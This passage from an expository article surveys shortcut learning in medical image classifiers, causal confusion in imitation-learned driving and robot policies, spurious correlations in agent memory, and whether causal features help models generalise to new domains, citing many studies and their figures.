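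The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is harder to interpret. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. A Mount Sinai case also counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Either difference might have changed the Indiana score even for a network that used only the lungs in each image.

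### How the COVID-19 datasets created a shortcut

In 2020, many research groups published networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Few hospitals had released images of the new disease, so the groups typically took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind, with 408 positive images taken from websites and from figures in scientific papers. The negative images came from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used, which ends in 2015, before the disease existed.

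The causal graph has two paths from the disease to the image:

- COVID-19 → changes in the lungs → image
- COVID-19 → which collection the image came from → markers, arrows, cropping and borders → image

The second path exists only because of how researchers assembled the data. It makes any feature that identifies an image's collection a perfect predictor of the label. Changes in the lungs are subtler and less reliable, since some infected people have clear X-rays. A network could therefore score perfectly on held-out data by recognising NIH images, without learning any signs of COVID-19.

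DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset that seemed less likely to let a classifier rely on features unrelated to disease. Its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images all came from the Valencia region of Spain, and the same research team had published both collections. But the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

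### Testing at a new hospital

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset also did much worse on the first one, so the shared region had not removed the problem.

A drop like this shows that something the network relies on fails to carry over, but it doesn't identify the cause. DeGrave and colleagues checked some alternatives to a shortcut. They tried simpler networks, which did no better. Because images from scientific papers might show unusually obvious disease, they also relabelled the Spanish images, counting a case as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, which makes a shortcut the most plausible explanation.

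Finding no drop would have been weaker evidence, because some shortcuts work in many hospitals. Suppose a hospital X-rays 80% of its COVID-19 patients in bed with a portable scanner, and 20% of its other patients. A network that detects only the portable scanner will have an AUC of 0.80 there and at any other hospital with the same percentages. At a walk-in clinic where everyone stands in front of the same machine, its AUC will be 0.50. A second test set can expose a shortcut only if the correlation behind it is weaker, absent or reversed in that set.

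DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex at new hospitals, and that differences in patients' positions appeared in both datasets. Some of the performance that remained when the networks were tested on data from Spain may therefore also have come from shortcuts. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

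Zech and colleagues give an example in which the shortcut comes from treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. A network that detects tubes could pass tests at many hospitals, then miss collapsed lungs in emergency department patients who don't have a tube yet.

### Looking at the image and editing it

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how strongly it influences a network's output. DeGrave and colleagues' maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. The maps help identify features unrelated to disease that a network may be using, but they show only where the network is sensitive. A highlighted diaphragm could reflect the patient's posture, and a highlighted lung could reflect the scanner's contrast.

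DeGrave and colleagues next trained a pair of generative networks to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and the reverse. The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, which is medically sensible, but also different markers and borders. The original classifiers usually changed their predictions when given these images. This confirms that the classifiers depend on at least one of the altered features. The test can't show how much each feature matters, because the networks change the lungs and the markers together.

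The researchers edited images by hand to test one feature at a time. They swapped the markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray and left everything else alone. The network's odds that the negative image showed COVID-19 rose about a million-fold, and its odds for the positive image fell by a factor of about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds for the negative image as much as the marker swap did, and none lowered the odds for the positive image as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive collection, raised the odds about 700-fold.

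This test is the strongest because it is an intervention, do(marker = the other collection's), that leaves the lungs in the image unchanged. It supports a claim about how the network computes its answer, at least for these images. But researchers can only edit features they have thought of, and they can't tell from an effect on one pair of images how much of the network's overall accuracy depends on the marker.

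### Shuffling the labels

Another test does not require guessing which feature is responsible. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis designed it in *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) for studies with many images of few patients or specimens. For example, if a laboratory photographs thousands of bacteria from a handful of samples, some resistant to an antibiotic and some not, a network could learn to recognise each sample by its lighting and recall its label, without learning to detect resistance.

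The test shuffles the labels between whole samples, so that every bacterium in a sample gets the same new label, then retrains and retests the network. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of label assignments for which the network scores at least as well as with the true labels. If the network also scores about 98% with shuffled labels, its 98% with the true labels is no evidence of a biological signal.

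With few samples, even a perfect result is weak evidence. There are 20 ways to assign the labels to three resistant and three susceptible samples. One of them swaps the two labels, which leaves the task unchanged, so the p-value can't go below 2/20, or 0.1.

Passing a permutation test would not have shown that the COVID-19 classifiers detected disease. If an analyst shuffled the labels between patients, the NIH images would still look like NIH images, but they would no longer all be negative. The shortcut would stop working, the score would fall sharply, and the original network would get a low p-value even though it relied on the shortcut. To detect the shortcut, the analyst would have to shuffle the labels between whole collections. With only two collections, there are two possible assignments, and a network could tell the collections apart equally well under either, so the p-value would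 be 1. That is the right answer, but an analyst would choose this version of the test only after suspecting that the network relied on differences between the collections.

### Equally accurate networks that disagree

In the COVID-19 data, the shortcut improved the held-out score, so training for a high score would favour it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a different problem. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can produce many models that have about the same held-out accuracy but behave differently in other settings. One of these models may rely on the right features, but their held-out scores don't show which one.

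Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days and when β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days, so both models fit the early case counts equally well. But the standard equations imply that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first model, compared with about 5% in the second. The forecast an analyst gets depends on where the fitting software happens to start its search.

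D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training. They then ran a stress test, which evaluates behaviour that the ordinary test set doesn't cover, on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The ten AUCs varied more on these photographs than on the 3,712 in the standard test set, and the smaller sample would not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two copies had almost identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

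A similar experiment with a network for skin conditions gave weaker results. Accuracy varied between copies for some skin types, but the variation looked larger than expected by chance for only one, type IV on a standard six-point scale (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues call that finding exploratory.

Underspecification makes an audit of a single model less informative, because a hospital that retrains the model may get one that behaves differently. DeGrave and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to recreate published COVID-19 classifiers from written descriptions. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built and audited hundreds of variants.

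### Auditing the data before training

Some shortcuts can be found in a dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. For each recorded attribute of the images, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph, G-AUDIT computes two scores. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability is how well a network can identify the attribute from the image alone. A classifier can use an attribute as a shortcut only if the attribute has both. In Zech and colleagues' data, the hospital had both, because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai and a network could identify the hospital from the image.

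Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin images that researchers use to train cancer classifiers. On both scales, 0 means no information.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
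| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three riskiest attributes. Image height has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which clinic or camera produced the picture, and the network could still detect it after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, senior researcher Mathias Unberath explains how such differences between clinics can arise. A cancer clinic and a general skin clinic use different cameras, and the cancer clinic often puts a ruler in the picture to track a tumour's growth. A classifier trained on images from both may fail on a phone photograph with no ruler.

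Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much an attribute with a utility score of only 0.05 could harm a classifier's performance. They added an artificial mark to the images, made it as informative about the label as the real attribute, and trained classifiers on these images. When they reversed the mark's relation to the label in the test images, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the mark was perfectly visible and real correlations seldom reverse completely.

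The tool can only score recorded attributes. A real symptom of the disease would score highly on both measures, as a shortcut would, so an expert has to judge which high-scoring attributes are shortcuts.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays. The networks detected both differences in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 images, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, supplied the Spanish positive images that DeGrave and colleagues had paired with negatives from another collection. The absence of these differences does not rule out shortcuts based on markers or posture, or shortcuts introduced by combining collections.

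### From a correlation in the data to reliance in the model

A dataset can contain a shortcut that a particular model doesn't use. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test separately whether the data contains a shortcut and whether a model uses it. They study text classifiers, whose inputs are easier to edit than X-rays. One task is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the standard training data for this task, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86). People who wrote the contradicting sentences often just negated the original.

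In UNMASK, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program keeps the patterns that correlate with the same label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier overpredicts that label on examples that contain the pattern but for which that label is wrong. A language model then rewrites sentences to remove each remaining pattern while preserving the meaning, and the program measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

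This procedure confirmed that BERT, a widely used language network from 2018, relied on nine of ten patterns. RoBERTa, a later version with the same basic design, relied on six. It did not use the patterns associated with contradiction, although they were just as strong in its training data. For classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative, the procedure found correlations but no reliance on them. An audit of the data alone would have flagged the patterns in every case, whether or not the model relied on them.

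The edits don't isolate the effect of a single feature as well as the marker swaps do. When a sentence contains several suspect patterns, the default is to remove them together, so some of the effect credited to one pattern may belong to another. Ravuru and Srivastava also used the confirmed patterns to repair the classifiers, which raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on a test designed to make such shortcuts fail.

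### Correcting a model that uses a shortcut

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five ways to repair an image classifier under conditions like those in medicine, with little data and a very strong shortcut. One method refits the network's last layer on a small balanced set of images, and another trains the network to do better on whichever group of images it handles worst. Two others suppress the shortcut in the network's internal values. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation, improved performance on new data most consistently. It generates altered copies of the training images that break the link between the shortcut and the label, and adds them to the training data.

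It was also the only one that did not require group labels, which record whether each image contains the shortcut feature. Labelling images by hand is often impractical, and the automatic tool that Delzer and Bender tried had trouble with complex features and very small groups.

Small groups also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose 98% of images follow the shortcut and a team holds back 200 for validation. Only four of those images go against the shortcut, so a classifier's accuracy on them can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, which is too coarse to choose between repair methods reliably.

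In the first COVID-19 dataset, no positive image came from the NIH and no negative image came from the web. Methods that rebalance groups cannot help, because those two groups are empty. DeGrave and colleagues add that a popular technique, which trains a network to ignore where an image came from, fails for the same reason. The source and the label match perfectly, so a network that ignored the source would also have to ignore the label.

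To prevent this, DeGrave and Janizek recommended in a Physics World interview that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images. Zech and colleagues' experiment supports this, since the performance gap between the training hospitals and Indiana almost disappeared when the two training hospitals had the same pneumonia rate. But a hospital that contributes both kinds may still scan its sicker patients on a different machine, as Mount Sinai did.

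## Driving by imitation: confusing the cause of an action with its effect

Shortcuts are more dangerous in a self-driving car than in an X-ray classifier because the car's decisions affect what its camera records next, whereas the classifier's predictions have no effect on the next X-ray.

Engineers can train a driving system by behavioural cloning, which means fitting a model, called a policy, to predict a human driver's action from what the camera showed at that moment. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera whose view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on these images can learn to brake when the light is on, in which case it fits the recordings well but drives poorly. If the engineers cover the dashboard and train the same network again, it has to rely on the road,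 for instance on a pedestrian stepping out, and the resulting policy fits the recordings and also drives well.

The light is an effect of braking, and the first policy treats it as a cause. Researchers call this failure causal confusion. The light predicts the driver's next action because both depend on the previous moment:

- pedestrian a moment ago → driver braked → light is on now
- pedestrian a moment ago → pedestrian still there → driver brakes now

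### Why more information can make driving worse

A made-up example shows why training would favour the light. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver stops ten times, for ten frames each time. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on will be wrong in the ten frames where the driver starts braking and the ten where the driver releases the brake, so it is right 98% of the time. A policy that looks for pedestrians, who can be hard to see, might be right 95% of the time. The policy that follows the light is then more accurate on both the training frames and held-out frames.

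When the policy drives, the light shows the policy's own last action. The car starts with the light off, so the policy never brakes. In the recordings, the light was informative only because a person watching the road controlled it.

A car's recent path can cause the same trouble, because it reveals what the driver has just been doing. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies with the same design in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One received the car's recent path and the other did not. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the recorded actions, so lower is better.)

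| | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted drivers better and drove worse, although the collision counts varied a lot between runs.

de Haan and colleagues then created the problem on purpose in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Some policies could see the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit drawn on the screen. Others saw random noise in place of the number, or the ordinary game images. All of them had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. But the policies that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform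 as well, or never did. In Pong they had the lower held-out error and still scored fewer points.

### How errors compound

Even without a brake light, a cloned policy can fail when its mistakes lead it into situations the expert never faced. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step. If the steps were independent, it would average 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps. But if the first mistake takes the car somewhere no demonstration covers, and every later action is wrong too, the average is about 5.

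In general, a policy with error rate ε can make up to about T²ε mistakes over T steps. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with DAgger, a method that repeatedly asks the expert what to do in the situations the policy reaches. With DAgger, mistakes grow only in proportion to Tε, but the expert has to keep answering these queries.

Spencer and colleagues also think "causal confusion" is the wrong explanation for the failure. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the policy can observe everything that influences the expert, so strictly speaking there is no confounding. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure to covariate shift, meaning that the inputs on the road have a different distribution from those in the recordings. With unlimited recordings of every situation and a flexible enough model, cloning would find the right policy.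 They add that plain cloning does very well on common benchmarks, which they consider too easy to show the problem.

They are right about the fully observed case. In the invented recording, the 20 frames where the light doesn't match what the driver does are enough in principle to show that the light doesn't matter, provided the policy's input includes what the driver saw. But Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden common cause would ruin cloning even with unlimited data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the brake light as such a case, where a hazard on the road is the hidden cause of both the braking and the light. If the camera misses a hazard that the driver can see, the light will remain a useful predictor however many recordings the engineers collect.

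### Choosing among causal graphs by acting

De Haan and colleagues tried to find the true causes from MountainCar demonstrations alone, using conditional independence tests. These tests check whether a variable still carries information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known.

| Variable | Information about the action (bits) | After accounting for the previous moment |
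|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second true cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Expert's previous action | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The test suggests that none of the three is a cause, and the false cause has the most information left. The test fails because the simulator computes each state exactly from the previous one, so the current state adds almost no new information.

Their own method uses interventions instead:

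1. **List the candidate graphs.** Each of the n variables in the state either has an arrow to the expert's action or does not, so there are 2ⁿ graphs.
2. **Train one policy for all of them.** At each training step, the program draws a random graph, written as a string of n ones and zeros. It blanks out every variable marked 0, gives the network the string along with the remaining variables, and trains it to predict the expert's action. The finished network acts as a different policy for each string.
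3. **Try some graphs out.** In one version, the policy for a chosen graph plays a whole episode and the program records the total reward. In the other, the program finds states where the graphs' policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and scores each graph by how well it matches the answers.
4. **Learn about all the graphs from the few tried.** A linear regression estimates how much each variable improves the score. The program then draws graphs that favour the helpful variables, and repeats.

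MountainCar has three variables and therefore only eight possible graphs. For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, and even 30 variables give about a billion possible graphs. The regression makes the search feasible by assuming that the variables' contributions add together.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the true causes. After tens of episodes, its policies did nearly as well as those trained without the previous action as an input. GAIL, a rival method that trains a policy to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. Randomly hiding inputs during training, a remedy from an earlier driving system, helped less. When the method used expert queries instead of running episodes, it needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which took hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on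 Hopper to reach similar rewards.

Playing episodes closed the gap on the Atari games Pong and UpNDown and narrowed it on Enduro. Asking the expert did not work on any of these games, perhaps because agreement with an expert only roughly predicts the score.

The method also depends on having the right variables. Replacing MountainCar's three variables with three mixtures of them lowered the reward from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries.

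These results are good evidence that a few interventions can identify the causes of an expert's actions when demonstrations alone cannot. They are weaker evidence about real cars, where trying out a wrong causal graph could cause a crash. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues had added the misleading variable by hand. Its own method needs no trial runs because it assumes that the previous action is the misleading variable. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues intervene only on each run's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a true cause, and they demonstrate the method on two simple control tasks.

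### Why a robust agent must have a causal model

The brake-light policy fails because it has the wrong causal model of driving. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask whether an agent could have no causal model and still cope with every change in its environment. They prove that it could not, under these assumptions:

- **The agent's decision does not affect the environment.** Packing an umbrella does not change the weather.
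- **The best decision depends on the environment.** If one choice were always best, the agent would not need to know anything.
- **The agent does well under a very large family of interventions.** The family includes every "local" intervention, which changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value. It also includes every lottery between such interventions. The agent knows which intervention or lottery applies.
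- **The payoffs are known,** and the variables include all common causes.

The proof shows how an observer could work out the causal model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose an agent has to decide, without looking outside, whether to pack an umbrella. It scores 1 if it has an umbrella in the rain or leaves it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. The observer wants to know P(rain | do(clouds)), the chance of rain if someone makes the sky cloudy.

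The observer sets up a lottery. With probability q, the observer makes the sky cloudy and doesn't interfere with whether it rains. Otherwise, the observer makes the day dry. When q is 0, the agent leaves the umbrella at home. As q rises, a perfect agent starts packing it exactly when the overall chance of rain reaches one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then 0.625 × P(rain | do(clouds)) = 0.5, so the chance of rain when the observer makes the sky cloudy is 0.8.

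A second lottery, between a forced clear sky and forced rain, gives the chance of rain under a clear sky in the same way. If that chance is 0.1, clouds must affect rain, and the observer has found a causal arrow and its strength without seeing the weather. The full proof works backwards from the payoff, repeating this for every variable that influences it. The proof holds for almost all environments, in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem.

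The agent need not be perfect. If its choices can fall short of the best by up to 0.05 points, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the observer could estimate anything from 0.76 to 0.84 instead of 0.8. When the shortfall is small, the error grows in proportion to it, and the observer may miss weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can make near-optimal decisions under these interventions.

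### What passing a robustness test shows

The theorem does not imply that a driving system which passes a robustness test must understand what causes what, because a real test covers only a few conditions. If the umbrella agent were tested only under forced clouds, it would pack the umbrella whether it estimated the chance of rain at 0.51 or 0.99, so passing would show only that its estimate was above one half. The observer learned the exact figure by varying q until the agent's decision changed.

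Richens and Everitt expect that agents which are robust to fewer changes have learned part of the causal model, but their theorem does not show which part. By "learned" they mean that the model can be calculated from the agent's choices. A network could meet that definition without storing the causal graph in any form an engineer could find.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent, since the training data may fit more than one causal model, as with Models A and B earlier. It is more useful for showing that an agent with a badly wrong causal model must do badly under at least some interventions in the family.

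Strictly, driving falls outside the theorem, because a driver's actions change the situation on the road. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks, and it holds "even under mediation", according to the title of a later paper cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026).

### Newer driving systems and robots

Many newer driving systems combine a camera, a language model and a planner, so they can describe a scene and explain what they are doing. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests whether these explanations reflect causal reasoning. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the causal questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not drive better, though with at most 13 models, the comparison could have detected only a strong correlation. When told to suppose that something in the scene was different, most models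 either over-reacted or kept to their original path. These results give no reason to accept a fluent explanation as evidence that a car brakes for the right reason. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open challenge for driving systems.

Robots that learn from demonstrations have the same problem. *CUPID* (2025) describes a robot that should pull a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book is stacked on top. Each motion was equally common in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulls usually had a white background. The researchers tested the robot against a white background and looked for the demonstrations that were causing its failures. A rival method attributed the failures to the stacked book. CUPID, which estimates how each demonstration affects the robot's performance, identified the horizontal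 pulls against white. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded 84% of the time. Collecting more demonstrations with the same imbalance would not have helped, because extra data reduces shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation (*When Listening Becomes Easier*, 2026).

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the misleading input comes from another model. A large model controls a robot, and a person takes over when the model goes wrong. A small module learns the difference between the model's action and the person's, and adds it to the large model's output as a correction. If the large model proposes moving 10 mm and the person moves 12 mm, the correction should be +2 mm.

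If the module sees that the large model proposed 10, it can output −10 plus its own guess at the right movement. This cancels the large model's proposal, so the module has to learn the whole task from a handful of corrections. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction is then equivalent to cloning the person from scratch. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a module that saw the proposal reduced this to 40.0%, and adding one that saw only the size of the proposed movement raised it to 95.0%.

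The trials were few, so the drop to 40.0% could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the large gap between the two modules. A large enough module with enough corrections could learn the whole task, so Guo and colleagues' proof does not support their claim that no amount of data would remove the problem. They also note that each known form of causal confusion has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

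### Agents that learn from their own records

Language model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often store notes on past attempts and look them up later. As with the brake light, an agent's actions then shape its future inputs. If it acts on a spurious correlation, it records the result, and that record can make it more likely to repeat the mistake.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies three ways in which stored experience can mislead an agent:

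- **A recorded common cause.** In a simulated household, agents that go to the fridge first tend to succeed. This is because some tasks involve cooling food, and the type of task affects both where agents go and how often they succeed.
- **An unrecorded common cause.** Skilful agents may both search a room in a spiral and succeed more often, but the memory does not record skill.
- **Selective storage.** Suppose the memory favours short attempts. An attempt can be short because the agent worked efficiently or because the food happened to be close by. Among the stored attempts, those without lucky locations are mostly efficient ones, so location and efficiency are correlated even if they are unrelated overall.

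The researchers searched the records of four benchmarks for correlations of these kinds and checked each one in two ways. The first was a conditional independence test. The correlation between going to the fridge first and succeeding fell from 0.62 to 0.03 once they controlled for the type of task.

The second check was an intervention. For the household tasks and a set of simulated science experiments, the researchers replayed attempts with the suspected common cause held fixed. For long conversations and online shopping, they had a language model rewrite the relevant part of the record. They counted a correlation as spurious only if it disappeared when the common cause was fixed and remained when the cause could vary. 21,972 correlations passed both checks, almost half of them from shopping.

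The second check is strongest for recorded common causes in the simulated environments. The researchers could not hold an unrecorded cause fixed, so they used a stand-in for it. A more direct test of the fridge correlation would have been to send agents to the fridge first on every type of task and see whether they succeeded more often.

The researchers then put the spurious correlations into agents' memories and asked questions designed to trigger them. These are the results for one language model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the household tasks, with two of the four memory systems tested:

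| Memory | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Misled by recorded cause | Misled by unrecorded cause | Misled by selective storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Memory made the agent much better at ordinary tasks but also much easier to mislead. Some of the added vulnerability comes from the comparison itself, since an agent without memory never saw the planted records. The table therefore shows how readily agents act on spurious correlations in memory, but not how often such correlations would enter memory in ordinary use.

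The proposed remedy, CAMEL, changes how the memory stores and retrieves notes. It represents each note as a list of numbers and subtracts the average of the notes written in the same situation, which removes much of what they share only because of that situation. It chooses which notes to keep by how new they are, regardless of the attempt's outcome. At retrieval, it favours notes whose relevance does not depend on features that mainly distinguish situations. With a different language model, Llama 4, and a memory system called G-Memory, CAMEL raised accuracy on the household tasks from 83.4% to 91.0%. The share of answers misled by an unrecorded common cause fell from 57.6% to 38.3%.

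## Sixteen prediction tasks: do causal features make models more reliable?

One proposed remedy for shortcuts is to train a model only on the causes of what it predicts. A pedestrian in the road is a reason to brake whoever is driving, whereas a brake light stops predicting braking once the policy controls the light. If causes generally remain predictive in this way, a model trained on them should keep working in a new domain, meaning a setting such as a hospital, state or year with its own distribution of data.

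### The worst-case argument

Suppose the features include every direct cause of the target, and the target is always produced from those causes by the same mechanism plus noise. A predictor that has learned the mechanism will then make errors of the same size whatever anyone does to the features. A predictor that also uses other features has no such protection. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the guarantee, which in simplified notation is:

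error(f_causal, new domain) ≤ min over f of max over Q of error(f, Q)

Here f is any predictor, and Q is any domain that interventions on the features could produce. The right-hand side is the lowest worst-case error that any predictor can achieve, and the causal predictor never exceeds it. The guarantee needs two main assumptions:

- The features include all the direct causes of the target.
- The new domain differs from the old one only by interventions on the features, so the mechanism that produces the target has not changed.

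An invented example shows what the guarantee leaves out. The graph is exposure → illness → symptom, where illness = exposure + noise, symptom = illness + noise, and both noise terms have variance 1. Predicting illness from exposure alone gives an average squared error of 1. The best predictor that uses both features averages exposure and symptom, and its error is 0.5.

Suppose a new clinic words its questionnaire differently, which raises every symptom score by c. The causal predictor's error is still 1, while the other predictor's error becomes 0.5 + c²/4. At c = 10 that is 25.5, but at c = 1 it is only 0.75. The causal predictor has the lower error only when c exceeds about 1.4. It does best in the worst case, but most new clinics may be far from that case.

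### Invariant risk minimization and the coloured digits

Choosing causal features by hand requires knowing the causes, and it doesn't work for images, where the features are pixels. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which is designed to find stable features automatically by comparing several training domains.

Their example task is to classify pictures of handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that classifies the shapes perfectly is right 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label for 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain.

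Ordinary training pools the two training domains. Colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in the pooled data, so the most accurate classifier follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree. That classifier is right 10% of the time in the test domain.

IRM splits the model into a representation, which turns the image into a few numbers, and a classifier, which turns those numbers into a prediction. It minimises the total training error while requiring that the same classifier be the best possible one for that representation in every training domain. Shape meets this requirement because the right confidence is 75% in both domains, but colour doesn't, because the right confidence for a red digit is 80% in one domain and 90% in the other. In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, IRM's predictions were correct about 67% of the time in the test domain, compared with about 17% for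 ordinary training.

The method has done much less well elsewhere. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a simple linear setting, IRM can need more training domains than there are misleading features. Two domains are enough if only colour is misleading, but if ink thickness, slant and background were too, two domains would allow a solution that uses the misleading features, meets IRM's condition, and has lower training error than the solution IRM is supposed to find. The paper also showed that a flexible nonlinear predictor can come very close to meeting the condition in training and still behave like an ordinary model on test data that differ enough from the training data, which is the situation IRM was designed for.

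Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared IRM and many rival methods on several image datasets, and none systematically beat ordinary training. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*: the conditions that would guarantee success, such as training domains that together cover every combination of causal and misleading features, can't be checked with only a few domains. They add that a method that strongly enforces stability can discard information about the causes along with the misleading features, and no classifier can then recover that information.

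### How Nastl and Hardt sorted the features

IRM could fail because it doesn't find the causes. Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem by choosing the causal features themselves for 16 prediction tasks, using published research and, for hospital data, a doctor's advice. The tasks used tables of personal or institutional data and covered health, employment, education, benefits and politics. Each task had a training domain and a separate test domain. For example, models predicting whether an employed adult earns more than $56,000 were tested on data from New England after training on data from other parts of the United States.

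In the diabetes task, the models learned from White respondents to an American health survey and were tested on respondents of other races. The survey supplied 25 features:

- **Causal (4):** education, sex, marital status, and having ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. A feature qualified only if it almost certainly affects the target and the reverse is hard to argue.
- **Arguably causal (13 more):** body mass index, exercise, diet, alcohol, income and others. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, for instance, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
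- **Anti-causal (6):** features that diabetes itself affects, such as high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke.
- **Other (2):** the respondent's state and the year of the survey.

For each task, Nastl and Hardt trained models on the causal features alone, on the causal and arguably causal features together, and on all the features. They used boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, along with several types of neural network and methods designed for robustness. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, they added IRM and four other methods based on causal ideas. They tried 50 settings of each method and chose among them using only data from the training domain. The main comparison included about 42,000 trained models.

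### What the models scored

In all 16 tasks, models trained on all the features were the most accurate in both the training domain and the new one, allowing for error bars. Models trained on the larger causal set came next, and those trained on the strict causal set came last. In seven tasks, the causal models also lost significantly more accuracy in the new domain than the models trained on all the features. They lost less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

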